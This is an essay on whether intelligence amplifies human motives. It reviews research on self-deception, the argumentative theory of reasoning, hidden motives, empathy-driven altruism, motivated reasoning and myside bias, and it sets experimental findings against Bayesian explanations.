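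Other theorists think people needed large brains mainly to learn from one another. To test this idea, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). On tasks about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time. On tasks that required copying a solution, following a gaze or understanding a gesture, the children were right about 74% of the time and the apes about half as often. If human brains were simply better at everything, the children should have led on both kinds of task. Critics pointed out that the apes may have been handicapped in the social tasks because the experimenters were human. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues built a model of brain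 growth that also emphasizes learning.

Learning from others is a social skill, but it is as useful for learning a trade as for outwitting rivals. Other people probably mattered to the growth of human intelligence, but the evidence that they mattered chiefly as rivals and allies is weak. Even good evidence for this wouldn't settle whether greater intelligence amplifies human motives, because that claim concerns differences between people alive now. Human legs evolved for travel, for example, but it doesn't follow that fast runners want to travel more than slow ones.

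### Deceiving oneself in order to deceive others

Whatever made the brain large, rivalry may still have shaped how people use it. The American biologist Robert Trivers suggested one way in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Liars give themselves away by nervousness and hesitation, and the people they lie to benefit from getting better at noticing. A liar who believes the lie shows no such signs, so selection might favour some degree of self-deception. In a 2011 paper, William von Hippel and Trivers added that believing one's own story takes less mental effort than keeping track of two versions, and that people punish an honest mistake less than a lie.

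One difficulty for the theory is that false beliefs harm the people who hold them. A man who overrates his own strength will start fights that he loses. It is also unclear how much help liars need to avoid being caught. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the research on lie detection in 2006 and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Von Hippel and Trivers answered that the lies in laboratory studies are mostly trivial and told by strangers, whom the listeners cannot question or check up on.

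Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the theory in *Deception and self-deception* (2019), in two experiments with 688 participants. Everyone took a difficult cognitive test. The researchers then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing other people, face to face, that they had done well. Before those meetings, everyone privately estimated how well they had done and could earn money for accuracy. Those who expected to persuade others were more overconfident than the rest. The researchers also gave participants noisy feedback, which raised some people's confidence by chance, and these people were then more persuasive.

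So the prospect of persuading someone can inflate a person's private belief, and the inflated belief can benefit them. Trivers proposed this mechanism, but the experiment can't show that it evolved to help people persuade, because children could learn for themselves that confidence is convincing. The experiment also compared people who had a reason to persuade with people who didn't, so it leaves open whether more able people deceive themselves more.

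### Reasoning as a way of arguing

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think reasoning evolved so that people could justify themselves and persuade one another. By reasoning they mean only the ability to find and judge reasons. Most thinking, such as recognising a face or guessing that it will rain, happens without any attention to reasons.

In *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier illustrates this with a couple, Sarah and Martin, choosing between a flat in Soho and one in Brooklyn. Sarah won't give up Soho just because Martin tells her to. He has to offer reasons, such as the lower rent and his shorter commute, and she can answer that her own commute would be longer. Argument benefits both speaker and listener when trust alone isn't enough, because the speaker can persuade the listener, and the listener can accept good advice she would otherwise have rejected.

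If that is what reasoning is for, it should work differently when people produce arguments than when they evaluate them. Someone producing arguments should be biased, because Martin won't win Sarah over by listing the merits of Soho. He should also be lazy, because Sarah could make dozens of objections, and waiting to see which ones she raises is less work than preparing for them all. But a listener should be hard to please and still able to recognise a good argument for a conclusion she dislikes, or she would gain nothing from listening.

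Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved some reasoning problems and explained their answers. The researchers later showed them answers and explanations presented as someone else's, but one was the participant's own. More than half of those who did not notice the trick rejected their own argument from a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it when it was wrong, so they were not just being contrary.

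One objection is that people often judge others' arguments unfairly, finding fault with whatever they don't want to believe. Mercier replies that a listener may see some force in an argument and still reasonably reject its conclusion if she was already very sure of the opposite. That's true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an example of unfairness can nearly always be explained as the result of a firm prior belief.

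It is also doubtful that bias makes people persuasive. A barrister prepares a better case if she can see the other side's. Someone with one chance to address an assembly can't wait for objections the way housemates can in conversation. And people remain biased when they think alone about matters in which a mistake will hurt them. Mercier answers that solitary reasoning uses the ability outside the setting it evolved for. He accepts that people reasoning alone sometimes change their minds because they can't find a good enough excuse not to.

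If Mercier and Sperber are right, reasoning serves a speaker's wish to win and also exposes listeners to reasons they would rather not hear. Mercier predicts that people correct one another better than they correct themselves, which experiments on group discussion can test. The theory is much less cynical than its reputation suggests, because arguing could not have lasted if it had usually left listeners worse off.

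### Are people's real motives hidden?

In *The Dark Side of Smart* (Nautilus, 2020), the evolutionary psychologist Diana Fleischman argues that human intelligence came more from competition than from cooperation. People evolved to outsmart one another in an arms race like the one that made cheetahs and gazelles fast. Cooperation needs little intelligence, in her view, because partners make it easy to guess what they want. Ants and naked mole rats cooperate more than any other animals but aren't known for their intelligence.

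But ants, unlike humans, do not choose their partners or negotiate terms, and those are the parts of cooperation that seem to take thought. Octopuses are also a problem for Fleischman's view, because they are clever and mostly live alone. She also suggests that evolution keeps people ignorant of their own motives because this makes them unpredictable to rivals. But people can be unpredictable without being ignorant of their motives, as a good poker player is when she deliberately varies her bets.

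Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson apply the same suspicion to institutions in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). In a passage that the writer Nat Eliason identifies as their thesis, they say that people act out of self-interest while trying not to appear selfish, and that their brains often hide these motives from the conscious mind so that it cannot reveal them. Simler and Hanson look for activities that do not achieve their official purpose and ask what other purpose these might serve. School, for example, teaches people but also ranks and certifies them for employers.

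Simler and Hanson argue that much medical care is a way of showing concern, like bringing food to a sick neighbour. They cite the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which began in the 1970s and randomly assigned American families to free care or to plans that charged them part of the cost. Families with free care used considerably more of it but were no healthier on average, though some poor people with high blood pressure did benefit. But people who don't achieve what they say they want may be making a mistake rather than pursuing something else. These families may have been unable to tell which treatments work.

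David Pinsof, an evolutionary psychologist who writes the newsletter *Everything Is Bullshit*, nearly always explains behaviour by hidden motives. The philosopher Dan Williams summarises his argument in *We Are Confused, Maladapted Apes Who Need Enlightenment*. Pinsof says intellectuals blame the world's problems on misunderstanding, an explanation that suits them because they sell understanding. He argues that people are rational and know their interests well, as one would expect of an animal that has survived for so long. They look foolish only if we believe them when they say they want truth and justice. They actually want status, power, sex and resources, which they pursue skilfully. Tribal loyalty wins them allies, and a small gesture towards a good cause improves their reputation with little effort. On this view, teaching people the facts will not help much, because they weren't mistaken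 about anything that mattered to them.

According to OSV's profile of him, Pinsof thinks nobody admits this because a bid for status fails once other people recognise it as one, so people need "sacred values" as a cover story. He includes himself and his readers in this, and thinks that someone who sneers at opponents for following their base instincts is also bidding for status.

Williams rejects Pinsof's conclusion. As the title of his reply states, he thinks people are confused, badly adapted to the world they live in, and in need of enlightenment. Yet in *Socially Adaptive Belief* (2021) he had himself argued that people tend to believe what others will reward them for believing, especially when being wrong does them little harm. So the dispute is over how much error such motives leave unexplained, and there are good reasons to think they leave a lot.

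Evolved creatures can be bad at getting what they want when their surroundings change. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes mismatch as a state in which an organism that evolved in one environment develops traits that harm it in another. A taste for sugar once led people to ripe fruit and can now give them diabetes. The desire for status may misfire in the same way. Caring intensely about everyone's opinion would have been useful in a band of fifty. But someone who lies awake because strangers online despise him, when none of them could ever help or hurt him, is not pursuing status skilfully. Pinsof ignores this possibility when he infers from humans' long survival that they are competent today.

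His method also makes his claim hard to refute. If a man's political posts win him friends, we can say he was seeking friends, and if they lose him friends, we can say he was courting some other audience. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing either what people know or who is watching, and seeing which change affects their behavior.

In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Gerber, Green and Larimer tested whether people are more likely to vote when their neighbours will find out. Before a primary election in Michigan, they sent some households a letter about civic duty. Others got a letter that listed which of their neighbours had voted in the past and promised an updated list after the election. Turnout was 29.7% among households that got no letter, 31.5% among those that got the civic duty letter and 37.8% among those that got the list. As Pinsof would predict, concern for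 reputation raised turnout far more than a reminder of civic duty, the motive people would probably have cited, although nearly 30% voted without any letter.

For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues told a random selection of Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This raised the share of towns using such letters by ten percentage points. Even on a cynical view of their motives, mayors want revenue, so some had been missing out on it because they did not know how to get it. Pinsof is right that information will not sway someone who benefits from ignoring it, but he is wrong to think that it can do little in other cases.

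### From evolved function to present motive

Hanson acknowledges that he uses "motive" in an unusual sense. In *Hidden Motives*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast he hosts with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he explains that the book looks for "distal" motives, which lie far from the behaviour. He finds them by asking what genetic or cultural evolution would have favoured. In another episode, *For Its Own Sake*, Callard suggests to him that, on his account, people who say they did something for its own sake are lying.

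A mother who gets up in the night to feed her baby tells the truth when she says she did it for the baby. Her devotion evolved because it helped her ancestors spread their genes, but spreading genes is not what motivates her. To find a *hidden* motive, one would have to show that she got up because of something else in her, such as a wish to look like a good mother, and not out of love as she believes.

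We also can't infer the motive from the advantage. David Buller made this objection to popular evolutionary psychology in Scientific American's *Evolution of the Mind*. He argued that saying our ancestors had to "induce potential mates to choose them" is too abstract to indicate what sort of mind they evolved. "Win allies" is just as abstract. A calculating person might win allies by pretending to care about them, but the economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that someone who actually cares might win more, because people want friends who will stay even when they no longer benefit from staying, and are fairly good at spotting those who won't.

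Trivers and Frank both start from the need to seem trustworthy to people who are watching for signs of deceit. In Trivers's account, people meet this need by falsely believing that they care about others, while in Frank's they actually do care. An observer can't tell the two kinds of people apart until helping requires sacrifice and is easy to avoid.

The American psychologist C. Daniel Batson built experiments around that moment. In the best known, published in 1981, 44 women watched another student, "Elaine", apparently receive painful electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Batson and his colleagues led half of them to feel strong empathy by describing Elaine's values and interests as very like their own. They also told half of each group that they could leave after two of the ten trials, and the other half that they would have to watch to the end. A person who wants only to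 stop feeling upset has no need to help if she can walk away. These are the shares who offered to take the shocks:

| | Could leave early | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

The women who felt little empathy mostly left if they could, as an egoist would expect, but those who felt a lot helped whether or not they could leave.

Egoists replied that empathy might make people more anxious for praise or more afraid of feeling guilty. Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986) tested the first explanation and found that empathic students offered to spend time with a lonely stranger even when neither she nor the experimenter would find out if they refused. If guilt was the motive, a good excuse should have made empathic people less likely to help. In 1988 Batson's group gave people an excuse by telling them that most others had declined. This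 reduced helping among people with little empathy but hardly at all among those with a lot.

Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. They gave participants a dummy pill and told them it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so that participants would not expect helping to improve it. Empathic participants then helped no more than others. Batson's group responded with an experiment in which some participants expected to watch a cheering film whether or not they helped, and the empathic ones still helped. Cialdini later suggested that empathy blurs the line between oneself and the other person, so that helping them is a way of helping oneself. Batson disputed the evidence, but even if Cialdini is right, this is an unusual kind of selfishness and hardly the kind Pinsof has in mind.

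These were small experiments on American students, and they can't rule out every possible selfish goal. But each egoist explanation implied that empathic people would stop helping under a particular condition, and in most of the tests they kept helping. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson added an evolutionary argument. Suppose one parent wants her child to be safe, while another wants only her own peace of mind and believes a safe child will provide it. The second parent's care is less reliable, because she might find peace of mind some other way. Selection for reliable care should therefore tend to produce parents who care about their children directly.

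Sincere concern for one person can lead people to treat others unfairly. In 1995 Batson and colleagues let participants move a seriously ill girl up a waiting list, ahead of children who needed treatment more urgently. A third of those who read about her objectively did so, compared with nearly three quarters of those who imagined how she felt. A clever person who felt such concern would have no selfish motive to hide, but could still use their intelligence to justify putting this child first.

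## How do motives affect reasoning?

People can't usually believe something just because they would like it to be true. A woman who hopes she is healthy will still accept test results that show otherwise if they are bad enough. Her hope can affect what she believes only by affecting how she handles evidence. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which is reasoning that depends partly on which conclusion the reasoner wants.

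Most later research builds on Kunda's account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She distinguished an accuracy motive, the wish to reach the true conclusion whatever it is, from a directional motive, the wish to reach a particular conclusion. She argued that people with a directional motive try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and draw the conclusion they want only if they succeed. They don't notice that their wish influenced which facts and rules came to mind, or that they might have built the opposite case if they had wanted the opposite conclusion.

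In one of the experiments she describes, students saw a man get a perfect score on some history questions. Some expected to have him as a partner in a trivia game and others expected to play against him. The future opponents rated his knowledge of history lower than the future partners did. They justified this by rating the average student as better at such questions and giving more weight to luck. But even they judged him better than average, because they couldn't explain away a perfect score.

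### From the search for evidence to the decision to stop

Motives can affect reasoning as soon as people choose what to read or whom to ask. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, review the evidence for each stage of reasoning and report that people generally prefer information that agrees with them. Even clinical psychologists show this preference when making a diagnosis. But its strength varies a lot between studies, partly because people also read their opponents to monitor them.

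Motives also affect memory. When researchers led students to think that introversion was desirable, the students recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and recalled them faster, than students led to admire extraversion. In a related experiment, extraverts came to see themselves as somewhat less extraverted, though still much more so than introverts did. Across many studies, however, Hutmacher and colleagues find that selective memory has only a small and inconsistent effect. Someone who likes a politician has a reason to forget his scandal, but also a reason to remember it so that they can answer critics.

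The evidence is clearest that motives affect how strictly people examine information. The American psychologist Thomas Gilovich suggested that people ask of a welcome claim "Can I believe this?" and of an unwelcome one "Must I believe this?" Almost any claim has enough support to pass the first test, but hardly any passes the second, because the evidence usually has some flaw.

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan used this idea to improve people's performance on a logic task in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*. They gave 44 students a questionnaire that classed them as high or low in "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their emotions are. The students then had to test a claim that everyone with high lability (or, for some students, low lability) in a group of monks and rabbis had died early. Four cards, each standing for one man, read "low", "high",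 "early death" and "late death", with the missing fact on the back. The students could turn over two cards.

To test the claim that people with high emotional lability die young, one has to turn over the cards marked "high" and "late death", because only an emotional person who lived a long time could refute it. Most people overlook the second card. When the claim was about the other type of person, 10% of the students chose correctly, compared with 46% when it implied that they themselves might die young.

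So a directional motive doesn't always make reasoning worse. Many of the threatened students used a skill that the others probably also had but saw no need to use. A motive causes problems when people check only unwelcome claims this carefully, because most of the errors they miss will then be in claims they want to believe.

Motives also affect when people stop looking for evidence. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez told participants they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. As Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* explains, participants put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see if it turned green. The researchers told some that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants hoping for green waited longer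 before deciding the test was over, and more of them tested themselves again. People with an unfavourable result also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more recent events in their lives that might have interfered with it.

A strong wish to be accurate helps people reason better when they have no preferred answer. Kunda cites experiments in which participants who expected to have to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions. But she suspected that when people also want a particular answer, extra care might increase their bias towards it by helping them find better justifications. Nobody had properly tested this when she wrote. In later studies reviewed by Hutmacher and colleagues, paying people to be accurate reduced the bias somewhat, which suggests that she was too pessimistic.

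### What politically knowledgeable people did

Taber and Lodge (2006), *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, did more than any other study to connect motivated reasoning with being well informed. They ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. Each student first answered questions about either gun control or affirmative action (measures that favour disadvantaged groups in hiring and university admissions). The student then saw a list of 16 hidden arguments, labelled with sources such as the National Rifle Association or the Democratic Party, and could open eight. Taber and Lodge told the students that they would have to explain the issue to other students, and so asked them to be even-handed.

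Next, the students rated the strength of eight arguments on the other issue, four on each side, while a computer secretly timed them. In the second experiment they also wrote down their thoughts about four of the arguments. The students also took a 17-question test of political knowledge, with questions such as what share of Congress can override a presidential veto.

The most knowledgeable third of students took 70–75% of their arguments from groups on their own side. Those who opposed gun control opened about six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from groups on the other side. When rating arguments, knowledgeable students and those with strong opinions took four to seven seconds longer on the ones they disagreed with. They seem to have used the extra time to find fault, since students wrote more about opposing arguments than about ones they agreed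 with, and nearly all of their comments on opposing arguments were critical.

Taber and Lodge used a regression to measure how closely the students' ratings of the arguments followed their earlier opinions. A coefficient of 0 means that a student's opinion made no difference to which side's arguments seemed stronger, and 1 means that going from one extreme of opinion to the other moved the ratings across their full range.

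| | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, first experiment | −0.23 (not significant) | 0.67 |
| Gun control, first experiment | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Affirmative action, second experiment | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.51 |
| Gun control, second experiment | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.48 |

This looks like amplification on affirmative action, but the result on gun control is less clear. In the first experiment, the least knowledgeable students were as biased as the most knowledgeable, and in the second, the difference between them was not quite statistically significant. Each figure is based on only 17 to 24 students.

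Taber and Lodge thought the pattern arose because knowledge gives people more arguments to defend their opinions with. In their view, ignorant students were less able and less motivated to defend their opinions, not more fair-minded. That may be right, but knowing how Congress works is not the same as cognitive ability, and people who follow politics closely usually care more about who wins. The experiments can't show that an intelligent person with no great interest in politics would be more biased than anyone else.

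Taber and Lodge found that reading a balanced set of arguments made opinions more extreme. Among the most knowledgeable students who rated arguments about affirmative action, opinions became 27% more extreme on average. This would support the entrenchment claim, but it has not held up well in later research. *Confronting Core Issues* reports two studies modelled on Taber and Lodge's in which opinions did not polarise and people became, if anything, slightly less certain. Its experiments also asked participants which political issue mattered most to them, then used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments for and against their position. None of the paper's three studies found polarisation. In large survey experiments on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage, Guess and Coppock (2020) found that people on both sides tended to move towards the evidence they saw. People may well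 judge opposing arguments unfairly and still learn a little from them.

### Does the judgement come before the reasoning?

In 2001 the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually reach moral judgments before they reason about them. They immediately see an action as right or wrong, then look for arguments to support that judgment, like a lawyer defending a client.

Haidt's best-known evidence comes from interviews about a story in which a brother and sister decide to have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students he and his colleagues interviewed said this was wrong. When they mentioned the risk of deformed children or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled out both. Many then gave up their reasons but said they still just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this "moral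 dumbfounding".

Edward Royzman and colleagues objected in 2015 that participants may not have believed the story. Many people in their own study doubted that such an affair could be harmless, which gave them a good reason to condemn it. When Royzman's group excluded these people, and those who thought incest wrong in itself, they found almost no dumbfounding. In 2020 Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied that people may agree with a reason that a researcher suggests even if they did not base their judgement on it. When they counted only reasons that participants came up with themselves and applied consistently to other cases, they found dumbfounding again.

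I think McHugh has the stronger argument. Most people can't state the rules of their own grammar, yet they follow them, so being unable to give a reason doesn't prove that there isn't one. But the dispute matters less here than it seems to, because the students had nothing to gain by condemning Julie and Mark. The interviews are evidence that judgement can come before argument, not that it serves status or advantage. Haidt also thought that people often change one another's moral intuitions by talking, even if they seldom change their own by thinking alone, which fits Mercier and Sperber's view of what reasoning is for.

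Kappes and Sharot, in *The automatic nature of motivated belief updating*, tested more directly whether bias requires reasoning. They asked 49 people to estimate the chance that each of 80 misfortunes, such as a burglary, would happen to them. After each estimate, participants saw the actual rate for people like themselves, and they later estimated again. For example, someone who had guessed 40% and saw 30% got good news. On average, people moved 10.7 percentage points towards the true rate after good news but 7.9 after bad news.

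Participants had to remember a code like "fA72B6" while they read the rate for some of the misfortunes. If people discount bad news by thinking of excuses ("I am a careful driver"), this distraction should make that harder and reduce the bias. The distraction made participants learn less overall, with an average change of 8.4 points instead of 10.2, but they favoured good news just as much. In another experiment, participants sometimes saw the rate for only half a second, which is too short to think of an excuse, and the bias was again no smaller.

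So people can discount bad news without reasoning their way out of it. If that is right, being bad at arguing doesn't protect someone from the bias. Intelligence might still worsen the bias by helping people defend their conclusion afterwards, or reduce it by helping them notice that they discounted the news. The experiments can't show whether it does either, because they compared the same people with and without a distraction rather than comparing people of different ability.

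Kappes and Sharot point out that they tested only beliefs about misfortunes and that deliberation may matter for other beliefs, as Dan Kahan's theory of political reasoning suggests. Critics of the method argue that the difference in how people respond to good and bad news can be a statistical artefact, and that an unbiased person needn't adjust equally to both. For example, a man who rarely travels by car has good reason to ignore the average risk of a car accident. Sharot and a colleague have defended the effect against these objections.

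### What a comforting belief costs

If discounting bad news were always harmful, one would expect people to learn not to do it. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explain why they often don't. In their account beliefs are useful for more than making decisions. Believing in your own talent can keep you working, and believing what your friends believe can keep your friends. People protect such beliefs by not asking a question, not opening a letter or letting a fact slip their minds. In its simplest form, the idea is that someone keeps a comforting belief when

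*b* > *p* × *c*

where *b* is what the belief is worth to the person who holds it, *c* is what that person will lose if a mistake leads to a bad outcome, and *p* is the chance that their own belief makes the difference between a good outcome and a bad one. Nobody has to work this out consciously.

Suppose a woman likes to think that a proposed tariff will make her country richer. Her friends approve of the belief, and holding it is worth $50 to her, but the tariff would cost her $2,000. The chance that her vote decides the matter is about one in ten million, so the expected cost of voting for it is a fiftieth of a cent. She has almost no selfish reason to find out the truth. Now suppose she is considering investing her savings in a firm that will lose her $2,000 if she is wrong about the tariff. Her own decision now determines whether she bears that loss, so the belief is no longer worth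 keeping. She may therefore reason more carefully when she invests than when she votes. If millions of others vote as she does and the tariff passes, each of them loses $2,000.

The argument assumes that the voter counts only her own losses. If the tariff would cost ten million people $2,000 each, the total loss would be $20 billion, and a one in ten million chance of causing it is an expected loss of $2,000. A voter who cared about strangers as much as about herself would have as much reason as an investor to get the answer right.

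*Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) describes a related model by the economists Brunnermeier and Parker, in which people balance the pleasure of optimism against the worse decisions it leads to. These models explain how people who are sensible about their own affairs can still be biased, but they don't establish whether intelligence strengthens or weakens that bias. An intelligent person can find an excuse for a comfortable belief more easily, but can also see more quickly that the excuse is bad.

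### Different beliefs without different motives

The main rival explanation of these experiments is that people judged the same evidence differently because they started with different beliefs, not because they had different motives. Prior beliefs ought to affect how people judge evidence. If a study reported that aspirin makes people taller, you would be right to suspect the study, even if you didn't care whether the claim was true.

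Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how this works. Suppose Ana is 90% sure that a youth curfew reduces crime and Ben is 10% sure. Both read a study that found it does. They each think there is a 50% chance that the study is sound, in which case it gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that it is worthless, in which case it is right half the time.

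1. If the curfew works, the chance of this result is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.7.
2. If it doesn't work, the chance of this result is (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3.
3. Ana's new probability that the curfew works is (0.9 × 0.7) ÷ (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), or about 95%. Ben's is (0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 21%.
4. The same rule gives their new opinions of the study. Ana now thinks there is a 62% chance that it is sound, and Ben thinks there is a 26% chance.

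They began with the same opinion of the study and now disagree sharply about it, just as partisans do in experiments. Yet neither wants the curfew to work or to fail, and both have made the best use of what they knew.

Ana and Ben have also moved in the same direction, and the gap between them has shrunk from 80 points to about 75. Bayes' rule easily explains why people rate studies that support their views more highly. It is harder to explain with Bayes' rule why people who read the same evidence move further apart, although that can happen if they also disagree about other things. Later researchers failed to find this polarisation, which removed some of the best evidence against the Bayesian explanation.

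*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combines 51 American experiments with more than 18,000 participants. To deal with this problem, it includes only experiments in which people judged information that was identical except for which side it favoured, so Taber and Lodge's did not qualify. In a typical experiment, people rated the methods of a death penalty study, and only the study's results differed. People tended to rate information more highly when it favoured their own side, with an average correlation of 0.245, equivalent to a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. Liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) were about equally biased.

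Ditto and colleagues admit that matching the information makes the Bayesian explanation less plausible but does not rule it out. In one experiment they discuss, Democrats and Republicans preferred a welfare policy when told that their own party supported it. A voter who trusts her party's judgement can reasonably treat its support as evidence that the policy is good.

One way researchers have tried to separate the effects of wishes from those of prior beliefs is to compare people who share a belief but have different things at stake. Kunda had people read an article saying that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who drank little. Consumption made no difference among men, who had presumably heard the same things about caffeine, or among women when the article instead described the risk as minor.

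Another approach is to measure beliefs and wishes separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Jared Celniker and Ditto in which people said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of an invented study, some knowing its results and some not. Both their beliefs and their wishes biased the ratings. But Hutmacher and colleagues note that people may believe a policy works because they want it to, or want it because they believe it works.

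Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) avoided this difficulty by creating the loyalty themselves. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, they gave more than 600 Americans a sham personality test and randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants judged whether statements were true, such as the claim that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. Because the assignment was random, the two teams could not have differed systematically in what they knew about either country. Yet team members accepted statements that flattered their own team more readily than those that flattered the other.

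This is good evidence that a wish to think well of one's group can bias judgement by itself. We can't infer from it how much of the bias of real Democrats and Republicans comes from that wish, because they also differ in what they have read and whom they trust.

Qiao also removed the group, leaving money as the only motive. Participants saw pictures of two carts, each holding an urn X and an urn Y with different proportions of purple and orange balls. A computer secretly picked a cart and one of its urns, then drew a ball. Participants saw the ball's colour and estimated how likely the urn was to be X. A purple ball might point to X if it came from one cart and to Y if it came from the other, so the same evidence had two competing explanations. In one part of the experiment, participants earned the same whichever urn was picked. In the other, they earned more if it was X, which gave them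 a reason to hope for X but no new information.

The prospect of more money raised the probability that participants gave to X by an average of only 1.7 percentage points, but the effect varied with how they reasoned. More than 60% of participants considered both carts and weighted each by how well it explained the colour, as Bayes' rule requires, and the money moved their answers by about half a point. About 17% picked whichever cart explained the colour best and ignored the other, and their answers moved by 8.4 points. Qiao argues that someone who relies on a single explanation can switch to a more welcome one, which changes their answer a great deal. If so, the effect should be largest when the two explanations fit almost equally well. The results leaned that way but were not statistically significant. Qiao did not assign people to a way of reasoning, so something else about those who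 relied on a single explanation may have made them easier to sway.

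## Are more intelligent people less biased towards their own side?

Qiao's participants differed in how they reasoned and Taber and Lodge's in what they knew about politics, but neither study compared people of different intelligence. *Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) did, using a short vocabulary test as a measure of IQ. The report dates from 1986, though it wasn't published in a journal until 2019, and it may contain the first use of the term "myside bias".

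### Arguments for and against one's own view

Perkins gave students questions on which reasonable people disagreed, such as one about a nuclear freeze and the risk of world war. Each student gave a quick yes or no and then listed their thoughts. In one experiment he asked 20 high school students to show what it is to think well about the question, not to persuade anyone. They produced an average of 3.5 arguments for their own answer and 0.7 against it. He then looked at how the number of arguments varied with IQ, and did the same with students from his other experiments:

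| Students | Correlation of IQ with own-side arguments | Correlation of IQ with other-side arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 20 in high school | 0.53 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| 99 in college, law school or graduate school | 0.37 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| 36 others in high school | not significant | not significant |

In the first two groups, more intelligent students gave more arguments for their own answer but no more for the other side, as the amplification claim predicts. But the third group did not show this pattern, and Perkins could not explain why. Counting arguments is also a rough way to measure bias, since someone may hold an opinion because she knows more reasons for it than against it.

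The students could think of many more objections to their own answers when pressed. After the 20 had finished, an interviewer asked them general questions and requested a set number of further arguments, without suggesting any. On average, they added 3.8 arguments for their own answer and 4.9 against it, seven times as many opposing arguments as they had first given. By the end, 45% of their arguments were for the other side. Most of the objections they considered strongest came from this second round.

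Simply asking students for reasons on both sides had a smaller effect. When an experimenter asked another 20 students to do this, the number of arguments they gave for the other side rose from 0.8 to 2.0, while the number for their own side fell slightly.

Only three of the 20 students switched sides in response to the interviewer's questions. More intelligent students were less likely to revise their confidence at all (a correlation of −0.55), and they tended to end up surer of their original answer. These results come from 19 students who had thought of all the arguments themselves. They may reflect entrenchment, but a clever student who searches hard for objections and finds only weak ones also has good reason to become more confident.

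Practice in arguing did little to make students more even-handed. First-year law students gave an average of 4.1 arguments for their own side and 0.9 for the other, and neither number changed significantly after a year of law school. Students in a high school debate class came to give one more argument for their own side but no more for the other, although their teachers stressed looking at both. Only a four-week course that drilled students in finding objections made them clearly more even-handed.

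Perkins also asked 39 adults about a major decision in their own lives, such as whether to change jobs. They gave 4.7 arguments for the option they favoured and 4.0 against it, compared with 2.5 and 1.4 on the nuclear freeze. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's idea that people reason more carefully when they will suffer the consequences of a mistake. However, Perkins had advertised for people in the middle of a difficult decision, who could presumably see both sides already.

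### Abortion, smoking and dangerous cars

Few researchers followed up Perkins's finding until the late 1990s. Stanovich, West and Toplak review the research that followed, much of it their own, in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013).

In 2003 Toplak and Stanovich had students write arguments for and against proposals such as making students pay the full cost of their university education. The students wrote more arguments for their own side, but the size of the imbalance was unrelated to their ability. In Perkins's study, the more intelligent students had favoured their own side more. The results may differ because Toplak and Stanovich asked for both sides from the start.

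The psychologist Paul Klaczynski and his colleagues gave people descriptions of flawed experiments whose conclusions they would either like or dislike. People with higher verbal ability wrote better criticisms of both kinds. But everyone criticised the unwelcome experiments more harshly and, as the independence claim predicts, the size of this bias was unrelated to verbal ability.

Stanovich and West found the same thing when people rated arguments about abortion that experts had judged about equally strong. Participants preferred arguments for their own side, regardless of cognitive ability.

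Stanovich and West also surveyed a large group of students about beliefs that people might find convenient. Smokers were less likely than others to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and heavier drinkers were less likely to acknowledge the risks of alcohol. George W. Bush's voters were more likely than John Kerry's to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer from terrorists. Stanovich and West found gaps of this kind on 15 issues, and the gap was no smaller among students of higher ability on any of them. But we can't tell how much of each gap comes from a motive. Some people may drink more because they believe that alcohol is fairly safe.

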